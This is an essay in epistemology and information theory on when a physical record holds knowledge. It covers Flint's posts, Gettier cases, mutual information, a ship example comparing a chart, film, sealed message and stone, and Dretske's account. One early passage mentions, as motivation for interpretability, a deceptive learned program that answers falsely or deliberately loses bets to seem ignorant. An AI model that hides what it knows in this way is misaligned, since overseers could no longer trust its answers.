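# When a representation counts as knowledge: correspondence, usable information and action

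## The question, the test cases and the measure of information

A physical thing carries information about something else when the two vary together. The width of a tree ring varies with that year's rainfall, the height of a thermometer's column with the temperature of the room, and the pattern of silver grains on film with what was in front of the lens. A record here means any such state, whether or not anyone reads it. People readily agree that some records hold knowledge (a chemistry textbook, a sea chart) and that others don't (the scratches on a pebble), but it is hard to define the difference in a way that handles a few awkward cases. Most philosophers have studied knowledge by starting with the person who has it. Information theorists and computer scientists, when they have studied it at all, have started with the record, asking how much information it contains and how hard that information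 is to extract.

### Pointing at a region

The independent researcher Alex Flint (2021) posed the question in purely physical terms in *The accumulation of knowledge*, a sequence of six online posts. Suppose somebody shows you a closed physical system, points to a region inside it and says knowledge is accumulating there. What does the claim mean, and how would you test it?

The opening post, Flint's *Problems facing a correspondence theory of knowledge* (2021), uses a shipping container with animals, plants and computers active inside it as its concrete case. Flint then replaces the container with a board of Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off, where a fixed rule sets each cell's next state from its current state and those of its eight neighbours. Somebody marks out a region of the board and makes the same claim about it. You don't know how the supposed knowledge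 is encoded, where any agent ends and its surroundings begin, or what mechanism does the computing. The most abstract case is a list of numbers that a fixed function updates at each step, and the claim is about some of the entries.

Flint requires necessary and sufficient conditions for the accumulation of knowledge, and they must imply that anything exerting goal-directed influence over the future accumulates it. The conditions must describe what happens in a region of space in physical terms, without assuming how the system is organised inside or outside that region. A definition therefore can't take "agent" or "computer" as a basic notion, or assume that the container has an agent in it, though it may build these notions from simpler ones and use people and robots as examples. The test need not be practical. It could require thousands of reruns of everything in the container, so long as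 it is clear what the test measures.

Flint wanted a theory of knowledge in particular because of its tie to influence over the future. He compares a ball rolling down a hill, a computer converging on the square root of two and a team of people building a house. Each reaches its end state even if something disturbs it on the way, but only the builders get there by accumulating knowledge. Natural selection also accumulates knowledge, since a genome comes to reflect features of the environment in which organisms had to survive. This notion of knowledge is wider than the everyday one, but it is narrower in another respect, since Flint told a reader that he meant whatever is both informative and ready for action. He conceded that this might stretch the ordinary meaning of the word.

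His question comes from machine learning, where an automated search can produce a capable program whose inner workings nobody designed. He wanted to find out what such a program knows by looking inside it, because a deceptive program could answer questions falsely and even lose bets on purpose to seem ignorant. He would want to know if a robot vacuum cleaner had built a sophisticated model of human psychology, even if it had never acted on that model.

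Flint (2021), in *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action*, restates the challenge by asking what makes an artefact bearing instructions for building advanced technology so different from an ordinary rock, or from a video camera that has travelled the cosmos recording data since the beginning of the universe. A definition of knowledge that can't distinguish the artefact from the other two has failed.

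### Truth, belief and justification

The first answers Flint tried treat knowledge as a match between a region and the rest of the system. The name of this account, the correspondence account of knowledge, makes it easy to confuse with a much older doctrine about truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Correspondence Theory of Truth* describes that doctrine as the view that truth consists in a relation to reality. In Bertrand Russell's 1912 version, a belief is true when there is a corresponding fact and false when there is none. Asking whether something is true in this sense presupposes that it has content, as a belief, sentence or proposition does. Flint's container holds only arrangements of matter, and whether any of them has content is part of the question.

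A claim can also be true without anyone knowing it. *The Analysis of Knowledge* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2001) gives the example of a coin toss that nobody checks. If the coin landed heads, it is true that it landed heads, even if no one has any way to tell. So one can give up the correspondence account of knowledge and keep the correspondence theory of truth, and Flint's arguments against the former do not affect the latter.

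That a true belief can fall short of knowledge is where the philosophical analysis of knowledge starts. On the analysis that most of the modern literature attacks, a subject S knows that P if and only if

1. P is true,
2. S believes that P, and
3. S is justified in believing that P.

The third condition is meant to exclude lucky guesses. *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (Gettier, 1963) showed that it does not exclude all luck. Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The president of the company has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket, so Smith concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith will get the job, and he also has ten coins in his pocket, though he hasn't counted them. His belief is true and he has good grounds for it, but those grounds have nothing to do with what makes it true.

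Philosophers call these Gettier cases, although they are far older than Gettier. The Indian philosopher Dharmottara, writing around 770, imagined people who look for water on a hot day, see a mirage, walk to the spot and find real water there under a rock. Russell's example was someone who looks at a stopped clock at the moment it happens to be right.

Many philosophers tried to repair the analysis with a fourth condition. One proposal was that S must not have inferred P from anything false. This condition excludes Smith's case but not James's. James looks across a park at a perfect robot dog and believes that there is a dog in the field. He is right, because a real dog is out of sight a few feet away, and he arguably hasn't inferred his belief from anything. Robert Nozick proposed instead that the belief must be sensitive, so that S would not have believed P if P had been false. The people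 in the desert fail this test because the mirage would have convinced them even if there had been no water. But the test also implies that George, who can see his hands and knows that he has them, does not know that he isn't the handless victim of a deceiving demon, because such a victim would believe he wasn't one. Most epistemologists found that combination unacceptable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that no analysis has won wide acceptance, and some epistemologists doubt that knowledge has an analysis at all.

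Flint surveyed this literature, mainly through the same encyclopedia article, and was disappointed. He thought too much of it is about what people mean by "know" and "believe", and too much maps out positions and how they relate. His more serious complaint is that it starts from a subject who has beliefs. To apply the three conditions to the shipping container, you would first have to identify which lump of matter is S and which of its states are beliefs, and that is close to what he wanted a definition to provide. This seems right about what he needed, but it is too harsh on the field as a whole, since at least one philosopher, Fred Dretske, based his account of knowledge on the flow of information. The problem raised by the Gettier cases also remains without a subject, because a mark on a piece of paper can match the world by luck too.

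### Four records aboard a ship

We can compare the proposed definitions by checking what each one counts as knowledge in a single example. The example below is invented, but most of its parts come from Flint: a sailing ship whose crew maps a coastline, a rock that light has struck, and a machine that records everything without interpreting it.

A closed system contains a ship and a stretch of coast with eight coves, numbered 1 to 8 from west to east. Exactly one cove has a harbour, and each cove is equally likely to have it. The ship sails the length of the coast in daylight and then heads out to sea. Four things aboard change during the voyage.

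The first is a chart. A crew member watched the shore, saw the harbour and wrote the number of its cove on a sheet of paper.

The camera on the mast filmed from the first cove to the last. The harbour is somewhere on the reels, among hours of surf, cloud and empty beach. Nobody has edited, labelled or watched the film.

In the captain's cabin there is a sealed message, which needs more explanation. It holds the same cove number as the chart, but under public-key encryption, a method with two keys: anyone who has the public key can lock a message with it, and the private key opens what the public key has locked. The encryption is also randomised. The procedure mixes fresh random digits into every message, so that locking the number 5 twice gives two quite different strings. Without this precaution, anyone aboard could lock each of the numbers 1 to 8 with the public key and see which result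 agreed with the message. Given the private key, every string opens to exactly one number. The public key is on the envelope. The crew have destroyed the private key, and the random digits with it. (A reader who commented on Flint's opening post had suggested something similar, a computer that stores only cryptographic hashes of what it observes, a hash being a scrambled fingerprint from which no one can feasibly work back to the original.)

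The last test case is a stone on the deck. Light from the shore fell on it throughout the voyage, as it did on the camera, but the stone had no lens to focus the light. Occasionally a photon excited an electron or broke a chemical bond. Which electrons and bonds were affected depended on the light that arrived, which depended very slightly on where the harbour was.

The ship is still afloat, and nobody has yet consulted any of the four.

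### Counting in bits

The standard measure of how closely two things vary together comes from the theory that Claude Shannon founded with *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* in 1948. He had an engineer's problem in mind, that of reproducing at one point a message from another. The theory starts from uncertainty. Let $X$ be the cove that has the harbour, and let $p(x)$ be the probability that it is cove $x$. The entropy of $X$, in bits, is

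$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\,\log_2 p(x).$$

With eight equally likely coves, every $p(x)$ is 1/8, the base-2 logarithm of 1/8 is −3, and the entropy is 3 bits. This matches the number of yes-or-no questions it always takes to find the harbour if each question halves the number of remaining coves, starting with "Is it one of coves 1 to 4?"

Now let $Y$ be the state of some record, and let $H(X,Y)$ be the entropy of the pair, the uncertainty about cove and record together. The mutual information between them is

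$$I(X;Y) = H(X) + H(Y) - H(X,Y).$$

If the cove and the record are independent, the uncertainty about the pair is the sum of the two separate uncertainties, and the mutual information is zero. If they vary together, the uncertainty about the pair is less than that sum. The difference is the mutual information, which is the average number of bits by which learning the record reduces uncertainty about the cove. The formula leaves out the computation needed to learn about the cove from the record, so it describes an observer with unlimited computing power.

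A few variations on the chart show how the numbers behave. Suppose that different crew members have different habits:

| What the crew member writes | $H(X)$ | $H(Y)$ | $H(X,Y)$ | $I(X;Y)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The right cove, every time | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Only "western half" or "eastern half" | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| The right cove nine times in ten, otherwise one of the other seven at random | 3 | 3 | 3.75 | 2.25 |
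| A number drawn from a hat | 3 | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| "5", whatever is on the shore | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| The right cove, but counting from the wrong end | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The last row shows that a record can have full mutual information and never be true. Someone who counts from the east writes 8 for cove 1 and 4 for cove 5, and with eight coves the number is always wrong. The mutual information is still the full 3 bits, because anyone who had noticed the habit could correct for it.

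The crew member who always writes "5" is the counterpart of Russell's stopped clock. One time in eight the harbour really is in cove 5, and an inspector who boarded the ship only on that occasion would find a chart that matched the coast and could not tell it from the careful crew member's. The formula cannot distinguish the two charts from a single run either. In one run, the cove has one value with probability 1 and so does the chart, so every entropy in the formula is zero, and so is the mutual information, whether the chart is good or bad. The charts differ in how they would have come out had the harbour been elsewhere. This is much the same thought as Nozick's, and it is why mutual information needs a probability distribution over many runs.

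Flint proposed to get one by repeating an experiment many times. In each run, an object sits in a different place in the shipping container, and a computer with a camera finds it. The experimenter then tallies the final state of the region against the final state of its surroundings. This can be done without knowing that the region contains a computer, which memory cells hold the position, or what code they use. The method also works at earlier times. If $Y_t$ is the state of the record at time $t$, then $I(X;Y_t)$ is zero for the blank paper at the start of the voyage and rises to 3 bits when the careful crew member writes the number down, which gives "accumulating" a definite meaning.

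The sample of starting boards still has to be chosen from outside the system. The rule of the Game of Life determines what each board leads to, but not which boards belong in the sample or how often each should occur, and the mutual information depends on both. In the harbour example, the eight equal chances are stipulated, as is any assumption about how much the weather, waves and light vary between voyages. That variation has little effect on the mutual information for a careful chart but a large effect for a stone.

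## Knowledge as a match between a record and the world

On the correspondence account, a region holds knowledge when its state matches the state of the world, and it gains knowledge as the match improves. For example, a surveyor who corrects a chart makes it match the coast better. Most people probably start from something like this view. It also suits Flint's requirements, because it might be possible to define a match between two arrangements of matter without mentioning agents or beliefs. But a match is hard to define. Flint tried three definitions, revising each time to avoid the counterexample that defeated the previous one.

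### Resemblance

The simplest definition of knowledge is a record that looks like what it records. Suppose we opened the shipping container and found a sheet of paper with markings laid out like the objects inside. If the markings matched the objects more closely over time, we would say that knowledge was accumulating on the paper.

Flint measures the likeness between a street map and an aerial picture of the same place, both in greyscale. The method pairs each point's brightness on the map with its brightness in the picture and tallies the pairs. The images resemble each other if one brightness helps to predict the other, and the mutual information between the two measures how closely they match. The samples are many places in one snapshot, whereas the measure in section one used many runs. The method also works for the figurines in a military planning room, whose positions can be paired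 with the coordinates of cities or people.

Suppose the harbour is in cove 5, and a crew member on our ship draws a strip of eight squares with a cross in the fifth. Matching squares to coves gives seven pairs of a blank square with an empty cove and one pair of the cross with the harbour. The mutual information over the eight places is 0.54 bits, the maximum for one harbour among eight coves. If the cross is in the wrong square, it is only 0.03 bits. We can therefore use resemblance to distinguish a right chart from a wrong one after a single voyage, which we cannot do with mutual information across many runs.

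But the result depends on which square is paired with which cove. The layout of a drawing settles this. If the map is a computer file, its cells may lie anywhere on the chip, in any code, and nobody looking at the chip would see a coastline. This case made Flint give up on resemblance. A defender of resemblance could ignore layout and let any cell stand for any cove. But then a row of eight pebbles, one of them white, matches the coast perfectly if we pair the white pebble with the right cove, and other pairings would make it match any other coast. Fixing the pairing by layout therefore wrongly excludes the file, while allowing any pairing wrongly admits the pebbles. Flint concluded that no notion of resemblance defined on a single snapshot can supply both necessary and sufficient conditions.

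The definition also has an odd consequence for the four records aboard the ship, because only the film looks like the coast. The digit 5 written on the chart looks no more like a harbour in the fifth cove than the sealed message does.

In *The Map-Territory Distinction Creates Confusion*, Gordon Worley objects that the distinction forces us to assume a territory before we have a criterion of truth by which to judge that assumption. He would instead call a belief true to the extent that it predicts what we experience. A commenter replied that it makes sense to talk about a complete list of the cells on a Game of Life board, even if no creature living on the board could write it down. The commenter seems right, at least for Flint's purposes, since Flint describes his closed systems from outside by stipulation. Worley's criterion would also require a subject who has experiences, so it would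 not apply to a sheet of paper.

### Bits shared with the surroundings

The second definition replaces likeness with mutual information between the region and the rest of the system, measured over many runs. This definition works for the computer file because the measure applies whatever encoding the file uses.

Three of the four records aboard the ship are easy to score. The chart has 3 bits of information about the cove. So does the film, because anyone who watched all of it and counted the coves would find the harbour. The sealed message also has 3 bits, even though the crew destroyed the private key. An observer with unlimited computing power could use the public key to encrypt each number from 1 to 8 with every possible choice of random digits, and see which number produces the string in the envelope. This would take far too long to be practical, but mutual information doesn't depend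 on computing time.

The stone's score depends on what else varies between voyages. If the weather, the waves and everything else aboard were the same every time, the light would differ only with the harbour's position. Each cove would then leave its own pattern of damage, and the stone would have 3 bits as well. If other things vary, it has less than 3.

The definition was supposed to pick out a few special regions of space, but it seems to cover far more. The light that enters the computer's camera in the shipping container also falls on the computer's metal case and marks it as it marks the stone. Flint asks whether the case then has as much knowledge of the object's position as the computer. His larger example is a rock orbiting the Earth, which absorbs light reflected from the planet and so gains a great deal of mutual information with human affairs. Rohin Shah, who summarised the posts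 for a newsletter, stated the general problem that nearly every region of space has high mutual information with the rest of the world.

Self-knowledge causes a different problem. A computer that examines its own processor with an electron microscope and draws up the circuit diagram is surely learning something. But the mutual information between any variable and itself is

$$I(Y;Y) = H(Y) + H(Y) - H(Y,Y) = H(Y),$$

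which is just its entropy. The microscope work doesn't raise it, and the formula applies equally to a rock, which is a perfect map of itself. The same thing happens if we compare a region with the whole system, because the whole includes the region. A coin that lands at random, unconnected with anything else in the container, has one full bit of mutual information with the container's total contents, since the coin is among them.

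One reader suggested looking at only part of the computer. Over many runs with differently built processors, the mutual information between the memory and the processor starts at zero and rises as the diagram takes shape. So the self-map seems to be a problem about where to draw the boundary. A careful choice of regions solves it, but the case of the rock in orbit is harder to resolve.

### Three replies about the rock

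duck_master, who commented on Flint's opening post, accepts that the rock knows. The traces of human affairs are in the rock, and someone who examined it at the quantum level for long enough could recover them, so why not call them its knowledge? What an object knows would then depend on the level at which we describe it. The rock described as a quantum object knows about human affairs, while the same rock described as an everyday object knows only roughly what it is made of and where its largest fractures are. Another commenter, TAG, asked how knowledge could ever be absent on this view. duck_master answered that knowledge as a whole cannot be, but that knowledge of a particular fact can, if nothing connects the object with that fact.

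This position is consistent, but it gives up the distinction that the definition was meant to draw between the chart and the stone. On duck_master's view, both know where the harbour is, at a fine enough level of description. Flint replied that he would worry much less about his robot vacuum cleaner if it had only recorded videos of people, even if the videos contained all the data needed to model human psychology.

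duck_master also needed a second notion for mathematics. Before using a calculator, duck_master did not know what 384,384 times 20,201 was, and afterwards did. The product is 7,764,941,184 in every possible run, so its entropy is zero, and nothing can have mutual information with it. For facts of this kind duck_master looks at what an agent would answer or bet, which is a test of a quite different sort.

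On the other two replies, the rock has little information after all. An example with invented numbers helps in judging them, and its pattern is general. Suppose the stone on deck has ten million bonds that light can break. Each bond breaks with a probability of 50.1% if the harbour is in the western half of the coast and 49.9% if it is in the eastern half. Given the half, the bonds break independently of each other. A single bond then carries about three millionths of a bit of information about which half the harbour is in. But the number of broken bonds averages 5,010,000 in one case and 4,990,000 in the other, and typically varies by only about 1,600 by chance. Anyone who could count the broken bonds would get the half wrong less than once in a billion voyages, so the stone as a whole has very nearly the full bit.

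One of Flint's readers expected the effect to disappear under less precise measurement, and in the example it does. An instrument that counts broken bonds to the nearest hundred thousand reads 5.0 million in both cases, so it cannot distinguish them, whereas a smudged and faded chart is still legible. A second reader made a similar point about stability. A chart moved a few atoms to the left is still the same chart, but a rock disturbed at that scale loses its record of human history.

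I think this is a real difference between charts and stones, but it doesn't yet give us a definition, because somebody has to choose the precision. We could choose whatever the naked eye can see, but that would exclude the genome, whose letters differ by a handful of atoms. If we choose a precision fine enough for the genome, we need a reason not to count the broken bonds as well. *Abstractions as Redundant Information* proposes keeping whatever appears in many places at once, which doesn't depend on anyone's eyesight. Every part of a gear reflects its overall rotation, but once we know the rotation, the rattling of one chunk of metal is independent of the rattling of another far away. That is a natural reason to keep the rotation and ignore the rattling. It is less clear that it lets us ignore the stone's trace of the harbour, because light from the harbour fell on every stone on the deck.

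The last of the three replies concerns what else might have affected the stone. Vikrant Varma, a research engineer at DeepMind, compares the imprint of the light to a one-time pad, a method of encryption that adds a string of random bits to the message. Write the cove number as three binary digits $A$, choose three random digits $B$, and let $C$ be their sum without carrying, so that each digit of $C$ is 1 when the corresponding digits of $A$ and $B$ differ:

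$$C = A \oplus B, \qquad I(C;A) = H(C) + H(A) - H(C,A) = 3 + 3 - 6 = 0.$$

If someone finds the string 010 and knows nothing about $B$, each cove is as likely as before. Varma suggests that the other influences on the stone act like $B$. As long as we are uncertain about them, the imprint is noisy, and the mutual information disappears.

(The comparison also shows what is special about the sealed message. With a one-time pad and a destroyed key, it would have had zero bits about the cove. It has 3 because public-key encryption merely makes the search for the answer very long.)

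How much information is lost depends on the kind of noise. Independent noise in each bond removes little, since each bond in the example was almost pure noise and the total still gave the answer. Noise that affects all the bonds together removes much more. If differences in sunlight typically shift the count by 500,000 between voyages, a difference of 20,000 due to the harbour is hard to notice, and the count carries only about 0.0003 bits about the harbour. But an observer with unlimited computing power could also use other features of the stone. The sun and the harbour may damage its faces in different proportions, in which case comparing the faces would separate the two influences. The mutual information is exactly zero only if the noise masks every trace that the harbour could leave. A one-time pad is designed to do this, but there is no reason to expect weather to do it.

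The closed system creates another problem. In the shipping container, or on the ship, the influences that blur the stone are part of the system and leave traces of their own. $B$ and $C$ together contain all 3 bits of information about $A$, even though $C$ alone contains none. If the region also includes the other stones and the deck, much of the information that the weather obscured may become recoverable.

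Varma concedes that the imprints would count as accumulating knowledge for an entity more certain about the other influences, and he gives photographic film as an example. The amount of knowledge in the stone then depends on whose uncertainty we use, whereas Flint wanted it to be a fact about a region. But Flint's own method requires somebody to choose the sample of starting states, so Varma has mostly exposed a dependence that was already there. Even if the noise reply succeeded completely, it would deal only with the stone, and the film and the sealed message would still have 3 bits each.

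### Digital abstraction layers

The third definition is a more principled form of the reply from coarse measurement. In *Knowledge is not just digital abstraction layers* (2021), Flint groups the fine-grained states of a system into coarse ones, and he lets the system's own behaviour decide which groupings are acceptable. A digital abstraction layer is a grouping in which knowing the present group is enough to predict the next one. In symbols, let $s$ be the fine-grained state, $T(s)$ the state that follows it and $f(s)$ the group to which $s$ belongs. The grouping is a layer if there is some rule $g$ for which

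$$f(T(s)) = g(f(s)) \quad \text{for every state } s.$$

The electrons in a computer's memory cell can have an enormous number of arrangements, which engineers divide into two groups, "high" and "low". Someone who knows which cells are high and which are low can predict the processor's next instruction, and so the next pattern of highs and lows, without knowing where any electron is. Engineers design the hardware so that this grouping allows such predictions, which most other groupings would not.

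In DNA, the fine-grained states are arrangements of carbon, nitrogen, oxygen and hydrogen atoms, and the coarse states are the four bases, A, C, G and T. Specifying the exact arrangement of atoms in one base would take a great many yes-or-no questions, but two are enough to identify the base, so each base stores two bits.

One example is a pattern in the Game of Life that itself runs Life. Each "cell" of the large game is a block of many thousands of ordinary cells, and machinery between the blocks carries signals from each one to its neighbours. If you know which blocks are on, you can use the ordinary rules of Life to work out which will be on next, without tracking the small cells. If you instead grouped boards by whether each row has an even or odd number of live cells, you could not work out the next group from the present one, so this grouping is not a layer.

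Flint's third definition of knowledge is the mutual information between the coarse states of such a layer in some region and the fine-grained state of the whole system. It includes what a genome stores about the environment of the organism's ancestors, what a computer stores in memory and what a brain stores in its synapse strengths. It is meant to exclude the marks that stray light leaves on rocks and computer cases.

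I doubt that it excludes them. We could put every fine-grained state in its own group. If the system is deterministic, each group then predicts the next, so the condition holds and we are back to the second definition. We could require the groups to be large, but then we would have to say how large, and choosing a precision raised the same problem. A less artificial grouping, which sorts the stone's states by which bonds the light has broken, also causes difficulty. If broken bonds stay broken, the present group predicts the next perfectly once the ship has left the coast, since nothing changes. While the ship is still passing the coves, new light makes the next group unpredictable, but the same is true of a computer's memory while its camera is running. The stone has no process that uses the pattern of broken bonds to determine what happens next, as a processor uses the pattern in memory,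 but the definition doesn't require one.

Flint had also hoped that layers would solve the problem of self-knowledge. A computer would count as learning about itself when the mutual information between its coarse and fine-grained states increased, and a rock would not. A reader pointed out that the coarse state is a function of the fine-grained one, so their mutual information is just the entropy of the coarse state. Flint agreed that he had overlooked this. The objection also applies beyond self-knowledge, because the definition compares the layer with the whole system, which includes the layer. Taken literally, the definition gives the highest possible score to a computer whose memory fills with random digits. The layer has to be compared with the rest of the system, as in the second definition.

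With that correction, the three definitions score the four records as follows.

| Record | Looks like the coast? | Bits about the cove, all physical detail counted | Bits about the cove, coarse states only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chart (a written digit) | No | 3 | 3 |
| Film | Yes | 3 | 3 |
| Sealed message | No | 3 | 3 |
| Stone | No | Up to 3 | 0, if we can rule out a layer made of broken bonds |

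So the chart, the film and a message nobody can open still have the same score, even if the definition does everything Flint wanted.

### Why making a chart from the film is never a gain

The chart has much less mutual information with the whole coast, as opposed to just the harbour, than the film does. The film records the shape of the waves, the movement of the clouds and the colour of the cliffs at every hour, while the chart records one digit. Flint gives a similar counterexample to his third definition. A computer that only records every image from its camera has at least as much mutual information with its surroundings as one that uses the images to build a model of them. By this measure, the recording computer also gains more knowledge than a person who forgets the details of what they saw but can build models and act on them.

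No refinement of the grouping can repair this, because it follows from a theorem, the data-processing inequality. Let $X$ be the state of the coast, $Y$ the film and $Z$ anything that someone computes from the film, such as a chart. The proof uses conditional mutual information, written $I(X;Z\mid Y)$, which is the average number of bits that $Z$ adds about $X$ for someone who already knows $Y$. The chain rule says that what two records tell us together is what one of them tells us, plus what the other then adds. We can apply it in either order:

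$$I(X;Y,Z) = I(X;Y) + I(X;Z\mid Y) = I(X;Y),$$

$$I(X;Y,Z) = I(X;Z) + I(X;Y\mid Z) \ge I(X;Z),$$

$$\text{so} \quad I(X;Z) \le I(X;Y).$$

In the first line, $I(X;Z\mid Y)$ is zero because $Z$ comes from the film alone, so someone who has the full film learns nothing more about the coast from $Z$. This remains true if the procedure also uses coin tosses unrelated to the coast. In the second line, $I(X;Y\mid Z)$ cannot be negative.

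Suppose a member of the crew watches the whole film, finds the harbour and writes down its number. By the first line, the cabin has exactly as much information about the coast with both the film and the new chart as it had with the film alone. If the crew member then throws the film overboard, only 3 bits remain. The total cannot go up at any stage. The theorem applies equally to a crew member who works out the tides, the geology and the best approach to the harbour from the same reels.

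A defender might count the information in the sheet of paper instead of the cabin, but this doesn't distinguish making a chart from copying. The paper did gain information, going from zero bits when blank to 3 afterwards. If the crew member had copied the reels onto blank film, the new film would have gained all the information in the old one, far more than the paper did.

We could also avoid the apparent loss by counting only information about the cove. The film and the chart then have 3 bits each, so discarding the film loses none of that information. But this still doesn't show a gain, and we would have to explain why the cove matters and the clouds don't. The reason is obvious to sailors, but it isn't part of the physical description of the system.

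Flint finds the result unacceptable. If the robot vacuum cleaner turned its videos into a model of human psychology, that step would be the one to worry him, although by the theorem it adds no mutual information. This also undermines his claim, about the second definition, that accumulating information is necessary, though not sufficient, for accumulating knowledge. If the vacuum cleaner gains knowledge while it works on data it already has, then knowledge can accumulate while information does not. He can still keep the weaker claim that a region with no information about some changeable fact has no knowledge of it.

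The theorem needn't hold for measures that take the observer's limits of computation into account, and on some of these, computation does add information.

### Mutual information as a starting point

Perhaps we expect too much from one quantity. One of Flint's readers argued in a comment for keeping the definitions "really basic". On this view, an object knows about an event in a broad sense whenever the two have mutual information, even if the object is a rock. Narrower kinds of knowledge are then built on this definition. Suppose something happens near you while you sleep, and its only effect on you is to slightly rearrange some cells, which you never notice. You have mutual information with the event, but the information isn't accessible to you. It would be accessible if having it made you better at achieving some goal. Flint liked the simplicity of this proposal and replied that it now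 needed a definition of a goal.

This seems to be the best defence of mutual information, partly because it makes such a weak claim. duck_master used the same broad notion and had to accept that the rock knows as much as anyone could extract from it. Here the rock's knowledge is only raw material, and the counterexamples don't count against the theory, since nobody claims that the chart and the stone differ at this level. The basic notion also has the advantage of still excluding some cases. The crew member who drew a number from a hat has a chart with zero bits of information about the harbour's position, so no amount of skill or computing power could recover the position from it. But the chart, the film, the sealed message and quite possibly the stone all pass this test, so whatever distinguishes the chart from the others has to come from the second layer of the theory, which the comment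 only sketches.

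## Dretske's account: belief caused by information

The philosopher Fred Dretske had already developed a two-layer theory of this kind in his book *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981). The lower layer is information, which any physical thing can carry. Knowledge, the upper layer, arises when information causes somebody to believe something. *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (Dretske, 1983) rejects the common view that information exists only for an interpreter. Dretske wants to explain why people can interpret what reaches them and television sets can't, so he can't assume an interpreter at the start. On his view, information existed before minds did, and minds developed out of it.

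### What a single signal carries

Mutual information isn't enough for this purpose, because it is an average and has no content. Suppose one message reports that your grandmother has had a stroke and another that your daughter is getting married. We can average the number of bits in the two messages, but there is no such thing as the average of the news. Dretske therefore defines what one particular signal carries. Let $r$ be the signal, $s$ the thing it is about, $F$ some property, and $k$ whatever the receiver already knows about the possibilities. Then $r$ carries the information that $s$ is $F$ if and only if

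$$P(s \text{ is } F \mid r, k) = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad P(s \text{ is } F \mid k) < 1.$$

A fuel gauge carries the information that there is petrol in the tank only if its reading makes that certain. The term $k$ stands for what the receiver already knows, since the same signal can carry more information for a better-informed receiver. Suppose a chess player has moved a knight, and you already know that only two squares were open to it. If you then learn that it is not on one of them, you have the information that it is on the other.

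The careful crew member's "5" carries the information that the harbour is in cove 5. A chart that reads "eastern half" carries only the information that the harbour is in one of coves 5 to 8. The chart that is right nine times in ten has 2.25 bits of mutual information with the harbour's location, but on Dretske's definition it carries no information about where the harbour is, because it leaves all eight coves possible.

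Dretske also requires the connection to hold by some law and not by coincidence. The thermometer in my room carries no information about the temperature of your room, even if the two are equally warm, because it would give the same reading if yours were colder. For the same reason, the chart on which somebody always writes "5" carries no information about where the harbour is, even on the voyage when it is in cove 5.

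### Why the probability has to be 1

Dretske holds that a chart that is only nearly always right does not carry the information that what it shows is true, mainly because information has to survive being passed along. He calls this the xerox principle: if C carries the information that B, and B carries the information that A, then C carries the information that A.

A lower threshold violates the principle. If 0.9 were enough, the crew member who is right nine times in ten would pass. But if a shipmate copies the chart with the same accuracy, the copy gives the right cove only about 81% of the time, so it falls below the threshold even though each of them met it. By the tenth link in such a chain, the chart is right less than 40% of the time.

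If the threshold were lower than 1, say 0.9, a signal could also carry the information that something is square and the information that it is red without carrying the information that it is both, since the probability of both can be below 0.9 when the probability of each is above it. And no threshold below 1 seems enough for knowledge. If someone draws a ball from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones, you can't know that it is red just from knowing what was in the bag. Similarly, someone with one ticket in a fair lottery of a million tickets can't know before the draw that it will lose.

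In *Probability and information*, a commentary published with the précis in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, Suppes (1983) denies that the copying and conjunction arguments reveal any problem. He replies that people expect information to decay along a chain of copies, and it does. It is also an ordinary fact about probability that two claims are less likely to be true together than separately. Suppes thinks that Dretske has moved from the real world to an idealised one. Every complicated experiment with a particle counter has some misses and false alarms, and scientists have been developing a theory of measurement error since the eighteenth century. Dretske had written that an attendant who reads a boiler's pressure gauge knows the pressure, but Suppes allows at most that the attendant knows the reading.

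Suppes seems right about how people use the word "information". But his examples don't affect the bag-of-balls example, which is about knowledge, and Dretske's verdict on it is hard to reject.

Dretske answers the problem of noise by arguing that we never count every logical possibility. The spring in a voltmeter could suddenly go soft, but engineers treat its stiffness as fixed when they work out what the needle indicates. He calls such background facts channel conditions, and compares them to the air we ignore when we call a refrigerator empty. Possibilities that we can't ignore do destroy information. If the boy coming through the door could be Jimmy's twin, you don't know that he is Jimmy, even if the twin is rarely home at that hour. Dretske admits that the choice of what to hold fixed is partly arbitrary or pragmatic, and argues that this is also true of our ordinary concept of knowledge.

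Scarantino (2015), in *Information as a Probabilistic Difference Maker*, points out that even if we take a doorbell's wiring for granted, a ring never makes it certain that there is a visitor at the door, because children ring doorbells and run away. In 1988 Dretske stopped requiring a law to connect a signal with what it indicates and required only some condition that explains why the correlation between them persists, but he still required that correlation to be perfect.

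Scarantino's alternative is to count a signal as informative whenever it changes the probability of something, and to measure the change by

$$\log_2 \frac{P(s \mid r)}{P(s)}.$$

For the chart that is right nine times in ten, this gives $\log_2(0.9/0.125)$, or 2.85 bits in favour of the cove written on it. When the chart is wrong, it gives about −3.13 bits for the cove where the harbour really is, so the chart is evidence against the true location. Weighting the two figures by 0.9 and 0.1 gives 2.25 bits, the mutual information from section one. So partial information can have a place in a theory of single signals. But Scarantino gives up the link between having information and being in a position to know, which was Dretske's reason for setting the standard so high.

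The strict standard seems at first to exclude the stone on deck. Counting its broken bonds can give the wrong half of the coast, though very rarely, so the count carries no information. But real charts also fail the standard unless we treat the crew's care as a channel condition. If we also hold fixed the chance events that blur the stone, the stone meets the standard too. Somebody has to decide what may vary, as with Flint's sample of starting states.

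### From information to knowledge

According to Jaeger (2004), Dretske holds that a subject knows that $s$ is $F$ if and only if the subject believes that $s$ is $F$ and the information that $s$ is $F$ causes or causally sustains this belief. "Sustains" covers a subject who held the belief before the information arrived. Dretske restricts the definition to what people and animals perceive and to facts that could have been otherwise, so it doesn't cover knowledge of, say, the product of two numbers.

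On Dretske's account, information causes a belief when the feature of the signal that carries the information causes the belief. This lets information count as a cause even though the physical signal seems to produce the effects. In his example, a friend has agreed to knock three times quickly, pause, and knock three times again. The pattern carries the information that the friend has arrived, so if the pattern makes you believe this, the information caused your belief. If any knock would have convinced you, you don't know that your friend is there, even though your belief is true and a knock caused it. The knocks may also scare a fly off the door, but the information doesn't cause that, because any other loud knocks would have done the same.

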